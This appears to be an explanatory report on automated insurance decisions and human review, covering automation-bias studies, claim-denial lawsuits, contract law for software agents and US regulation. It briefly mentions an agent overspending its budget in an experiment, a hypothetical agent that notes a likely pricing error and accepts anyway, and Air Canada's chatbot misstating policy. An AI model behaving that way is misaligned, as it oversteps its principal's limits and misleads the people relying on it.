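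Reviewers may also correct only part of an error. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, people estimated a percentage from tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. When the AI's estimate conflicted with their own, they gave it a weight of about 0.43 in their final answer. They gave it a weight of 0.60 when the two agreed, but that difference could be due to chance. If an adjuster would have valued a claim at $12,000 and the software proposes $8,000, giving the software's figure a weight of 0.43 and the adjuster's own figure the rest produces a payment of $10,280. If $12,000 was right, the claimant is still underpaid by $1,720, even though the review would look diligent in the records.

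The evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effect may depend on the task. It also notes that most medical experiments involve discrete choices, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involve a quantity on a continuous scale. A settlement is a quantity, so even the medical evidence is only a rough guide to the effect of giving an insurer's reviewers less time.

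### Bulk denials by health insurers

Two American lawsuits concern professional reviewers with real workloads. Both rest on allegations that no court has yet decided.

The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", on some claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used the PxDx algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". If they are right, doctors formally approved each denial beforehand but did not examine the individual claims. Cigna calls the suit "baseless" and says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

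In March 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Patients cannot easily tell which process produced a refusal.

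One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026 and two remain, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the parties proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

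The other lawsuit concerns nH Predict, which projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used it to deny coverage in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool only guides discussions about care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

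The most relevant allegation is that managers wanted the reviewers, who were clinical employees, to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The news site STAT reported this, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, employees would have more room, but one who gave a patient five extra days would have to take five days from other patients. If the report is accurate, reading each file more carefully would have changed little, because the employees had little freedom to act on what they read.

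In March 2026 the court granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify a class. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that customers paid for a promised claims review process and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. On this theory, the loss of human review harms customers even before anyone denies a claim.

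These cases are a poor guide to negotiated commercial claims. A health insurer decides whether a treatment meets fixed criteria, and its refusal takes effect whether or not the patient agrees. A settlement needs the claimant's acceptance, and the food manufacturer has a broker who can reject a bad offer and argue about an exclusion. The insurer's incentives also differ, because a wrongful denial usually saves the insurer money, at least at first, whereas a negotiating program can also overpay, which the insurer will want its reviewers to catch. The allegations are more relevant to claims for written-off cars, where one company makes many similar decisions about people without professional help.

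Appeals find many mistakes in health insurance. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of private Medicare plans in which nearly 82% of appeals over prior authorization succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure can't be taken as the share of all denials that were wrong. If 50 of 1,000 patients who were denied appealed and 41 won, nobody would have looked again at the other 950 denials.

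### Errors left by each form of review

The number of errors left after review depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose an insurer's software agrees 1,000 settlements, 4% of them contain an error, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the files they see. If *E* is the number of errors (here 40), *s* the share of them that reaches a reviewer and *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches (here 0.7), then *E*(1 − *sd*) errors remain.

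| Form of review | Files reviewed | Errors in those files | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prior approval of every settlement | 1,000 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Random 20% sample | 200 | 8 | 5.6 | 34.4 |
| Exception review, with a rule that finds 75% of errors | 200 | 30 | 21 | 19 |
| Exception review, with a rule that finds 5% of errors | 200 | 2 | 1.4 | 38.6 |
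| Review on appeal, if customers contest 5% of errors | Only appeals | 2 | 1.4 | 38.6 |

Reviewing a random sample takes as much work as using the good routing rule, but leaves about 34 errors instead of 19. Better reviewers could not close that gap, because even perfect ones would leave 32 errors if they saw only a random fifth of the files. The figure of 34 also makes the sample look better than it is, because the insurer would have to reopen settlements it has already paid in order to correct the errors it finds.

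Prior approval has the best result in the table, but it needs five times as many reviews. With 33 hours of staff time, an insurer can spend ten minutes on each of 200 files or two minutes on each of 1,000. If the shorter reviews catch only 40% of errors, prior approval leaves 24 errors, more than the good routing rule does. It leaves fewer only if the shorter reviews catch more than 52.5%.

Reviewers can introduce errors too. If they wrongly change 3% of the 960 correct settlements, prior approval creates about 29 new errors and removes 28 old ones, so the insurer would have slightly fewer errors with no review. A 3% rate is plausible given how much adjusters disagreed in the noise audit. Training could raise it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), efforts to make reviewers aware of automation bias may lead them to overcorrect.

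Exception review works only if the rule flags the decisions that contain errors. A rule that sends every settlement above $50,000 to an adjuster selects by size, and large settlements may be no more error-prone than small ones. A rule based on the software's confidence can fail too, as it did in two of four cases in Singh and Bhowmick's prototype. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) leaves the design of such triggers to future work, but its experiment suggests one. The experiment tests decisions that depend on connecting facts in the application, outside data and the underwriting guide, and a contradiction between two of those sources would be a good reason to call an underwriter.

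Disagreement between two AI systems is another possible trigger. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with the help of two AIs. The AIs agreed in 55% of 682 cases, and teams that switched to an agreed answer were usually right. Teams made more mistakes when the AIs disagreed. If an insurer's systems agreed at the same rate, reviewing every disagreement would mean reviewing 45% of settlements, more than twice the 20% in the table. It would also miss any error that both systems made, such as one caused by the same outdated list of repair prices.

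To find out what its rule misses, an insurer must also check some of the files that the rule lets through. In the example, the good rule leaves ten errors among 800 unreviewed settlements. If the insurer checked 50 of those at random each month, its reviewers would find about five of the missed errors in a year. This would correct few errors, but the insurer could learn that all five came from one repair shop's invoices.

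Random checks also measure the error rate, but they understate it when reviewers miss errors. If the true rate is 4% and reviewers catch 70% of errors, they will report 2.8%, and the insurer can correct that figure only if it knows what share they miss. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows how to divide such checks between groups of cases. If the variance of the automatic judge's errors is five times as high in one group as in another, the best audit rate for that group is the square root of five, or about 2.2, times the other's. If the groups are equal in size, about 138 of 200 audits would go to the group with the higher variance and 62 to the other.

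### Reasons to keep reviewers who miss errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) criticises laws that rely on people to prevent harm from these algorithms. Much of the evidence above supports similar doubts about human review in insurance. There are still reasons to keep a reviewer who catches fewer errors than expected.

Review can deter cheating even if most of it goes unnoticed. Suppose a repair shop learns that an insurer's software accepts an extra $500 on a bill. If reviewers check a random 20% of bills and catch 70% of the errors in them, the shop has a 14% chance of being caught. If being caught costs it $5,000 in lost business, padding the bill costs $700 on average and gains $500, so even a shop that cares only about profit would send the correct bill. This works only if the insurer imposes the penalty, and none of the experiments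 described here measured deterrence.

A person can also explain a decision and change it for a reason that the software had no field for. A claimant who asks why an offer is $4,000 lower than expected may learn that the insurer never received one hospital bill, and can then send it. But the adjuster can only explain the decision properly after reading the file. An adjuster who only clicked "approve" would have to come up with a reason afterwards, and it might not be why the software chose the figure.

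Accountability has a similar condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a requirement, called tracing, that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An adjuster with two minutes per file and a target to match the software's figures would hardly meet this requirement, even with their name on every settlement. The manager who set the limits and the target might be a better person to hold responsible.

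Holding reviewers to account can also make them too cautious. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI recommendations less when a human-resources evaluator could see that they did. The researchers matched this drop by overruling 14% of the recommendations that the other workers had accepted. An adjuster who fears looking lazy might likewise change a correct figure to show they did some work.

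### Designs that make review more accurate

Reviewers can give their own answer before they see the software's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two arrangements across ten sets of data in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The second arrangement was more accurate, mainly because people rarely changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them, while the second person tended to side with the AI when it was right. People were better at rejecting wrong advice in the usual arrangement, but wrong advice that contradicted them was less common than correct advice that did.

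This would suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether an exclusion applies or whether a car is worth repairing. It is harder to use for amounts, because if a second adjuster stepped in whenever the first differed from the software by more than 10%, most claims would probably need two adjusters, given the differences in the noise audit. For amounts, averaging independent estimates may work better. Kahneman says in the Conversable Economist interview that four independent assessments at least halve the standard deviation of the error. If one adjuster's estimates of a claim typically miss by $4,000, the average of four would miss by about $2,000, although any bias they share would remain. Paying four adjusters may be worthwhile for a large loss such as a burned factory, but it is too expensive for a damaged bumper.

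Software can also check a person's finished work, instead of the person checking the software's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested this with experts who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Experts working with AI typically did no better than the AI alone at finding individual awakenings. But experts who used a transparent AI to check their finished work often did better than the AI alone on the total counts that matter to doctors. An adjuster could similarly value a claim first and then see which bills the software flags as missed. This saves less time than approving a draft, so insurers may use it mainly for large claims.

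Recording the first figure also lets the insurer measure automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the standard measure, which is how often a person who was initially right switches to a wrong answer after seeing the software's. To use it, the insurer needs claims for which it knows the right answer, such as old files with a clear mistake in the software's draft.

Reviewers' reliance on an algorithm can also be tested without knowing the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, examines whether reviewers decide differently about the same applicant when the algorithm's score changes. An insurer could run a similar test on closed claims, telling half its adjusters that the software valued a neck injury at $9,000 and the other half that it valued the injury at $11,000. If the figures they approve differ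 by nearly $2,000 on average, the adjusters are mostly passing on the software's number. A difference of only $200 would mean they are largely making up their own minds, though they may still be wrong.

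## Who is bound and who pays when software agrees terms

When the software makes a mistake, the legal outcome can depend on whether a person looked at the deal before it took effect, though this rarely decides whether a contract exists.

### Contracts that no person saw

In 2007, the High Court in London heard a tax dispute about a system that Software Solutions Partners supplied for brokers to buy policies from insurers. The customs authority had decided that the software could assess and accept risks on the insurers' behalf, and later that the company's services were not exempt from value added tax, according to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007).

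The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the system worked. A broker typed in the details of the risk. The software calculated quotes from criteria that each insurer had agreed in advance, and decided whether the risk was acceptable without referring it to the insurer. When the customer accepted a price, the software produced the policy. The High Court concluded that the insurers had invited brokers to make contracts this way and had undertaken to honour the resulting policies, including policies they did not yet know about. It compared the system to a ticket machine in a car park, whose owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money.

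The court in that case considered contract formation only as a step in a tax argument, and no insurer or policyholder was contesting a policy. Its view is nevertheless orthodox law. The Singapore court relied on it in a case where both sides of a trade used programs, and in 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that existing contract law could accommodate contracts recorded or performed by computer code.

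American law reaches the same result by statute. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act. It covers only parties that have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

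A federal statute in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023) fills the gap in New York and expressly applies to insurance. Under it, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped form it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. This rule does not apply to notices that cancel health or life insurance.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' commission on trade law, wrote a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can adopt as a statute. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to whoever used the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another method. An unexpected result does not change the attribution. If a buyer's agent overspent its budget, as happened in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the purchase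 would still count as the buyer's act.

The Model Law covers language models as well as programs that always give the same output, but it has force only in countries that have enacted it. It leaves some room to argue about who counts as the user. If an insurer quotes through another company's platform, it is probably the user for its own share of the risk. But UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists control over the system's settings as one relevant factor, and the insurer may have little control over them.

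### A quote with a missing zero

Suppose an insurer's software agent quotes a furniture factory £18,000 for a year's fire cover when the correct premium is £180,000. The broker's software agent, instructed to take the cheapest quote that meets the client's needs, accepts within a second. Under the principles above, there appears to be a contract at £18,000. The insurer's best chance of avoiding it is the law of mistake.

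In English common law, one party's mistake makes a contract void, as if it had never existed, only if the mistake concerns a term and the other party actually knew of it. Singapore follows the same rule. In 2005 its Court of Appeal released an online shop from orders for more than 1,600 laser printers because the buyers knew that the price was wrong. The shop had listed the printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854.

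A mistake about the background to a deal does not release a party from it. In a 2008 English case, Statoil settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount because an employee had the wrong date for when a cargo was unloaded. The other company noticed the error and said nothing, but the High Court still held Statoil to the settlement.

The outcome therefore depends on where the zero was lost. If the insurer's pricing model calculated £180,000 and the program that wrote the email dropped a zero, the insurer made a mistake about a term. But if the software misread the factory's value as £2 million instead of the £20 million given in the submission, and correctly calculated £18,000 from that figure, the insurer offered the price its system had calculated and was wrong only about the factory's value. An English court might well hold it to £18,000 in that case, even if the broker had noticed the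 error.

### Whose knowledge counts

If the insurer did make a mistake about a term, it still has to show that the other side knew of the mistake, even though the other side was a program. *Quoine* is the leading decision on this problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices. The exchange ran short of orders, and its software wrongly classed two customers as unable to repay their loans. The software then began buying Ether on their behalf at the best price available.

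B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to ask for 10 bitcoin per Ether if there were too few orders to work from. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for Ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the trades were binding. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was a mistake about the background, not about a term. To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output). They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to take advantage. They decided that he had chosen the figure mainly to keep his software running and protect his firm.

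Knowledge gained later also counts if it is gained before the contract forms. The programmer emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" the morning after the trades, which was too late to affect the result.

On this approach, the furniture factory probably keeps its £18,000 policy, because the broker's programmer gave the agent an ordinary instruction to find the cheapest suitable quote. The result would probably be different if the programmer had added a rule to accept any quote below a fifth of last year's premium before the insurer could correct it. It could also be different if the agent had first shown the quote to a human broker. A broker who expected about £180,000 and saw £18,000 would probably know something was wrong, and if they clicked "accept" anyway, the contract could be void.

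If the broker must approve the terms first, the client can therefore lose a bargain it would have kept under full automation. This is a poor reason to remove the broker, because a policy that holds only if nobody noticed an error is risky to own. But the two sides' choices about human review affect their legal rights as well as their error rates. The majority in *Quoine* observed that the traders had chosen not to bargain for "a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the contracts their programs made.

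### Language models and the dissent

The majority's reasoning fits language-model agents badly. A language model may respond differently to the same quote each time, and the engineers who trained it did not have fire insurance in mind. The closest equivalent to the programmer is the broker's employee who wrote the agent's instructions. But the agent could write in its working notes that a quote looks like a typing error and then accept it anyway. No person would have known about the error, yet it would be strange to treat the broker's side as unaware of it. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own". UNCITRAL considered including a rule on states of mind in its Model Law but left the matter to judges.

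Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court who sat on the Singapore appeal, dissented. He agreed that the customers' mistake did not concern a term of the contract, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under equity, a more flexible body of rules. He thought a court should be able to undo a deal if any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that a fundamental error had occurred, and if undoing it would not harm B2C2 or a third party.

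This test is easier to apply to a language model, because nobody has to reconstruct what a programmer was thinking. A price 250 times the market rate is plainly an error, and a tenth of the expected premium probably is too. But the underwriters in Kahneman and colleagues' audit typically differed by 55% on the same risk, so it can be hard to tell whether a quote of £100,000 is a mistake or a competitive price. The insurer could also lose under this test if the client had already turned down other quotes or shown the policy to a bank.

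The table applies five rules to the dropped digit, assuming that no person at the broker saw the quote.

| Rule | What the insurer has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| English common law | The other side actually knew of a mistake about a term | The contract stands, though no English court appears to have decided whose knowledge counts for software |
| *Quoine*, majority | The programmer, or the person running the program, knew or should have known of such mistakes and exploited them | The contract stands |
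| *Quoine*, dissent | A reasonable trader would have seen a fundamental error at once | The insurer can probably cancel if nobody has relied on the policy |
| General American law | The other side had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable | The insurer has a fair chance of cancelling |
| UNCITRAL's article 8 | It could not reasonably have expected the quote, and the other side should have known that | The client probably cannot rely on the quote |

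In England, only the existence of the common law rule is settled. *Quoine* is not binding there, and the Singapore judges noted that English authorities doubt whether equity can help when only one party is mistaken. Mance's approach may therefore be unavailable in England, where most London market disputes would go to court. Article 8 is closer to his view, but it is optional even for countries that adopt the Model Law, partly because UNCITRAL did not want to disturb national contract law.

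The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act mostly leaves software errors to the general law of mistake, but it gives a special right to an individual who makes an error while dealing with a program that offers no chance to correct it. It also protects a party that follows an agreed checking procedure when the other party fails to follow it and so misses an error. For example, a broker and an insurer might agree that their systems will compare every premium received with a second copy sent separately. If the insurer's system does this but the broker's skips a comparison that would have revealed a transmission error, the insurer can avoid the effect of the wrong figure.

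Firms can also write their own rule into the contract that governs their dealings. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted with UNCITRAL, provides standard terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. A broker and an insurer could agree, for example, that either may cancel within 24 hours if the premium is less than half of the previous year's. The client would then need temporary cover for that period, because a loss such as a factory fire could occur before the deadline.

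### When a chatbot gives wrong information

Software can also cause a loss by misdescribing an existing contract. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

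The Air Canada decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts, but few lawyers would expect a company to escape responsibility for its own website. By analogy, an insurer whose chatbot wrongly tells a shopkeeper that a policy covers floods could have to compensate the shopkeeper for relying on the answer. A commercial broker with the policy wording on file would find it harder to show that trusting the chatbot was reasonable. The passenger did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada knew the answer was wrong, which makes this kind of claim simpler than one based on mistake.

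### What an insurer knows if only software read the file

Knowledge also matters when an insurer refuses to pay because the buyer left something out. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a British business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys insurance. It must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask further questions. Consumers have a separate, lighter duty.

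If the food manufacturer's submission states clearly that the factory walls contain combustible panels, the manufacturer has disclosed them, and the insurer can hardly complain that only its software read the page. Disclosure must be reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer, whether or not a particular underwriter noticed it. The outcome is less certain if the panels are mentioned only on page 3,100 of the file. A person might never find that page, while a language model could in a minute, and no court seems to have decided whether a prudent insurer now has such a model.

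The case is harder if the manufacturer left out a fact because the insurer already had it, perhaps in an engineer's report from an earlier claim. A business need not volunteer what the insurer knows or ought to know. Under section 5 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, however, an insurer "knows" something only if at least one individual who takes part in the decision on its behalf knows it. It "ought to know" information in its own records only if the information is readily available to such an individual. If a program makes the whole decision, there may be no such individual. On a literal reading, the insurer then neither knew nor ought to have known about the panels, even though its software retrieved the report and used it to set the price.

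A court could avoid this result by treating the people who set the software's rules as participants in each decision. At Ki, for instance, staff decide how much freedom the algorithm has and monitor the business it writes. But the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* say section 5 is aimed at those who make "the particular underwriting decision", essentially the underwriter, and a portfolio manager may never have heard of the factory.

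A court also cannot easily rely on the older rules about what a company knows, because, according to the notes on section 6, Parliament meant to replace them for this purpose. Section 6 also counts "blind eye" knowledge, where someone suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, but automating a department is not the same as doing that.

Little else supports the literal reading. It would let an insurer improve its legal position by removing its underwriters, which Parliament surely did not intend. The outcome is still arguable, and a broker can protect the client by repeating old facts in every submission. A broker could also ask for a clause that treats the insurer as knowing whatever its systems received. In any case, the law treats the insurer as knowing facts that are common knowledge or that any insurer of food factories would be expected to know.

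The buyer gets no similar advantage from using software. In law, a company knows what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and it ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, including information its broker holds. If the broker's software agent read the report about the panels and left them out, the manufacturer has probably failed in its duty, even though nobody at either firm saw the report.

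Wynter and Harrison (2015) explain in *The Insurance Act 2015* that proportionate remedies now partly replace the insurer's old right to cancel the policy after such a failure. Suppose the manufacturer paid a premium of £370,000, and the insurer would have charged £420,000 had it known about the panels. If the omission was neither deliberate nor reckless, the insurer can reduce a claim to 370/420 of its value, or about 88%. After a £10 million fire, it would pay £8.81 million, leaving the manufacturer £1.19 million short.

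The insurer has to prove that it would have charged more if it had known the missing fact. With a deterministic program, it can enter that fact and rerun the calculation. But if a language-model agent negotiated the premium, 20 reruns might give 20 different premiums, and the parties could argue over which one to use.

### Who bears the loss

In the case of the missing zero, the insurer bears the loss if the contract stands. It receives £162,000 less than it should and still has to pay for a fire. If the contract is void, the risk moves to the client, who may find out only after the factory has burned down. The client would then probably sue the broker for £20 million for failing to arrange valid cover.

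Either firm could try to recover its loss from its software supplier. The Model Law does not affect such claims, which depend mainly on the supply contract. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, or £60,000, the insurer recovers at most that amount and bears the other £102,000. It recovers nothing if its own staff entered the wrong setting. An English court can strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but it may be reluctant to do so for an insurer, whose business is judging risks.

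In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission considered whether autonomous systems could cause harm for which nobody is liable. It raised the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality but proposed no reforms. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or personality of their own. Legal personality would not help the furniture factory much unless the software also had money or insurance to pay with.

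American brokers have a limited defence when electronic contracting procedures are faulty. According to Insurance Journal's *Senate Validates E-Signatures* (2000), the agents' trade association feared that its members would have to use insurers' electronic procedures and then be blamed for faults in them. Congress responded with a provision, now in the U.S. Code, that covers brokers acting under the direction of a party to an electronic contract. They are not liable for deficiencies in the agreed electronic procedures if they were not negligent, did not help to develop the procedures and did not depart from them. A broker that used an insurer's signature system might qualify, but one that set up its own negotiating agent probably would not. The defence is also unlikely to cover a bad price, which is hardly a fault in the signing procedure.

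### Professional indemnity insurance and AI exclusions

Professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions cover in the US, normally covers a broker's liability to clients. It pays when a professional's mistake costs someone else money. It should pay if the broker's agent omits the panels and the manufacturer claims the missing £1.19 million from the broker. It would not usually help an insurer that has charged too little, because nobody is suing the insurer.

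The limits of these policies matter more with software because it repeats its mistakes. Suppose a broker's software agent leaves the same fact out of 40 submissions, and each client loses £100,000. The broker's policy pays up to £2 million per claim, after the broker has paid the first £25,000. If the losses count as 40 claims, the indemnity insurer pays £75,000 on each, or £3 million in total, and the broker pays £1 million. If the policy treats losses from one cause as a single claim, the insurer pays £2 million and the broker has to pay the other £2 million.

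Many policies do not mention AI. Insurance Insider's June 2026 article *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* compares this with "silent" cyber risk, where insurers found they might have to pay for computer attacks under policies not designed to cover them. In 2019 Lloyd's told insurers to make clear whether they covered such losses. Insurance Insider reports that early rulings on AI have held the businesses that use it liable, rather than its developers, and that falling prices make insurers reluctant to add exclusions. A broker can therefore probably still find cover without an AI exclusion, but that may change if prices rise.

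Some American insurers have already drafted exclusions for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings and sells claims software, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader one for several other kinds of policy, including professional liability.

Cover would depend on the exact wording of the exclusion. If a policy excluded any claim "arising from the use of AI", the broker could lose its cover for the missing panels even if an employee had read the software's draft and sent it. If it excluded only decisions that no person approved, the broker would be covered as long as the employee's click counted as approval. English law generally applies the exclusion when a covered cause and an excluded cause combine to produce a loss, so the claim could still fail even if the employee's carelessness was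 a covered cause.

The duty of fair presentation also applies when the broker buys its own indemnity policy. If a broker lets software accept quotes without approval and does not tell its indemnity insurer, the insurer may pay only part of a later claim. Regulators may also impose penalties, and indemnity policies often exclude fines.

These disputes have hardly begun. In *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers*, Hughes (2026) quoted Dru Corfield, an associate at SDV Fenchurch, on 2 December about the firm's experience so far: "I can say 100% we haven't seen that class of coverage issue". But Corfield advised brokers to check their policy wordings and invest in controls before claims emerge. He was concerned, among other things, that an insurer could be bound by a contract it never intended to make. His statement covers only one firm, and an omission in a submission written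 this year may come to light only after a fire, a reduced payment and a claim against the broker.

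## What regulators require and what they have enforced

Courts deal with a bad agreement after it has caused a loss, while regulators can set conditions on how firms make decisions. Few regulators require a person to review decisions made by insurance software. Where such rules exist, they nearly always protect individuals, and often only from a refusal, not from a poor offer.

### The American model bulletin

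The American states regulate insurance, so a national approach usually begins as a text that the NAIC drafts and each state can adopt or ignore. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a bulletin on AI, which reminds insurers that decisions affecting consumers must comply with existing insurance law, whether software makes them or only supports them (NAIC, 2023). Maryland's commissioner described the bulletin as "interpretive", and it is neither a model law nor a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*.

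Under the NAIC's model bulletin, insurers are expected to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy from suppliers. Sullivan & Cromwell's *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* (2023) notes that the bulletin sets no specific metrics for testing outcomes. The bulletin also does not require human review, but insurers should weigh the extent of human involvement in the final decision, among other factors, when deciding how strict their controls need to be. An insurer could therefore comply while using software to value 1,000 written-off cars a month without an adjuster, but it would need to justify its testing.

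By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to a list from NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance. The list shows nothing for the other 22 states, including Florida.

The bulletin also addresses only insurers that hold a certificate of authority, a licence to operate in the state. Many large or unusual commercial risks go instead to "surplus lines" insurers, which can cover them without that licence. Lloyd's syndicates write much of their American business this way. The bulletin therefore often does not address the insurers most likely to negotiate a complicated factory risk.

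### Questions about the human in the loop

An insurer can have a governance programme on paper without following it, so regulators have been developing ways to examine what insurers actually do. In March 2026, 12 states began testing a common set of questions about AI in financial examinations, reviews of how insurers treat customers and more general inquiries, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The questions are now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that industry trade groups had heavily criticised the project before the pilot began. The NAIC aimed to adopt a final version at its national meeting in November.

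The draft in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) goes further than the regulators' earlier surveys. Under the draft, an insurer has to explain whether a human is in the loop for systems that directly affect consumers, whether those systems handle high volumes, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced them. For each high-risk model, it must again state whether the model automates, augments or supports a decision. It also has to explain how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether the system's actions can be reversed.

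The draft counts generative and "agentic" models separately from older kinds, and its claims category includes subrogation. A state could therefore learn that an insurer uses a negotiating program, but the form has no question about whether the other side uses one too. Its opening table counts systems and models, not decisions, so it has the same gap as the earlier surveys. The later question about volume would help fill this gap, but examiners can leave that part out.

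At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said the answer he heard most consistently about governance was that a human was in the loop. Iowa's commissioner asked whether insurers were putting this in writing. Imsirovic replied that most of it came up in conversation and that he had not seen much documentation.

He also proposed a more demanding test, which is whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. An insurer should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. This would be a useful addition to the questionnaire. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are right, its reviewers lacked that authority. One example would prove little, though, so examiners would also need to know how often this happens.

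Regulators also want to know more about the firms that supply AI models and data to insurers. Alston & Bird (2026) describe an NAIC proposal for a registry of these firms. If one supplier's program misread a common type of medical bill, a registry could help regulators identify the insurers that had used the program.

### Unfair claims practices

Older law gives American claimants more concrete protection. Most states have adopted a version of the NAIC's model Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act. McGuireWoods, a law firm writing for policyholders, quotes the model act's ban on refusing claims "without conducting a reasonable investigation based upon all available information". Insurers must also adopt reasonable standards for prompt investigation and settlement. A separate provision addresses low offers by requiring insurers to attempt a fair settlement in good faith once their liability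 is reasonably clear.

None of these duties requires a person to do the investigating. A program that reads all 112 pages of a demand might satisfy them better than an adjuster who skims the first ten. McGuireWoods argues that if an insurer cannot explain a refusal because an opaque system produced it, courts and regulators might doubt that the insurer had a reasonable basis for the decision.

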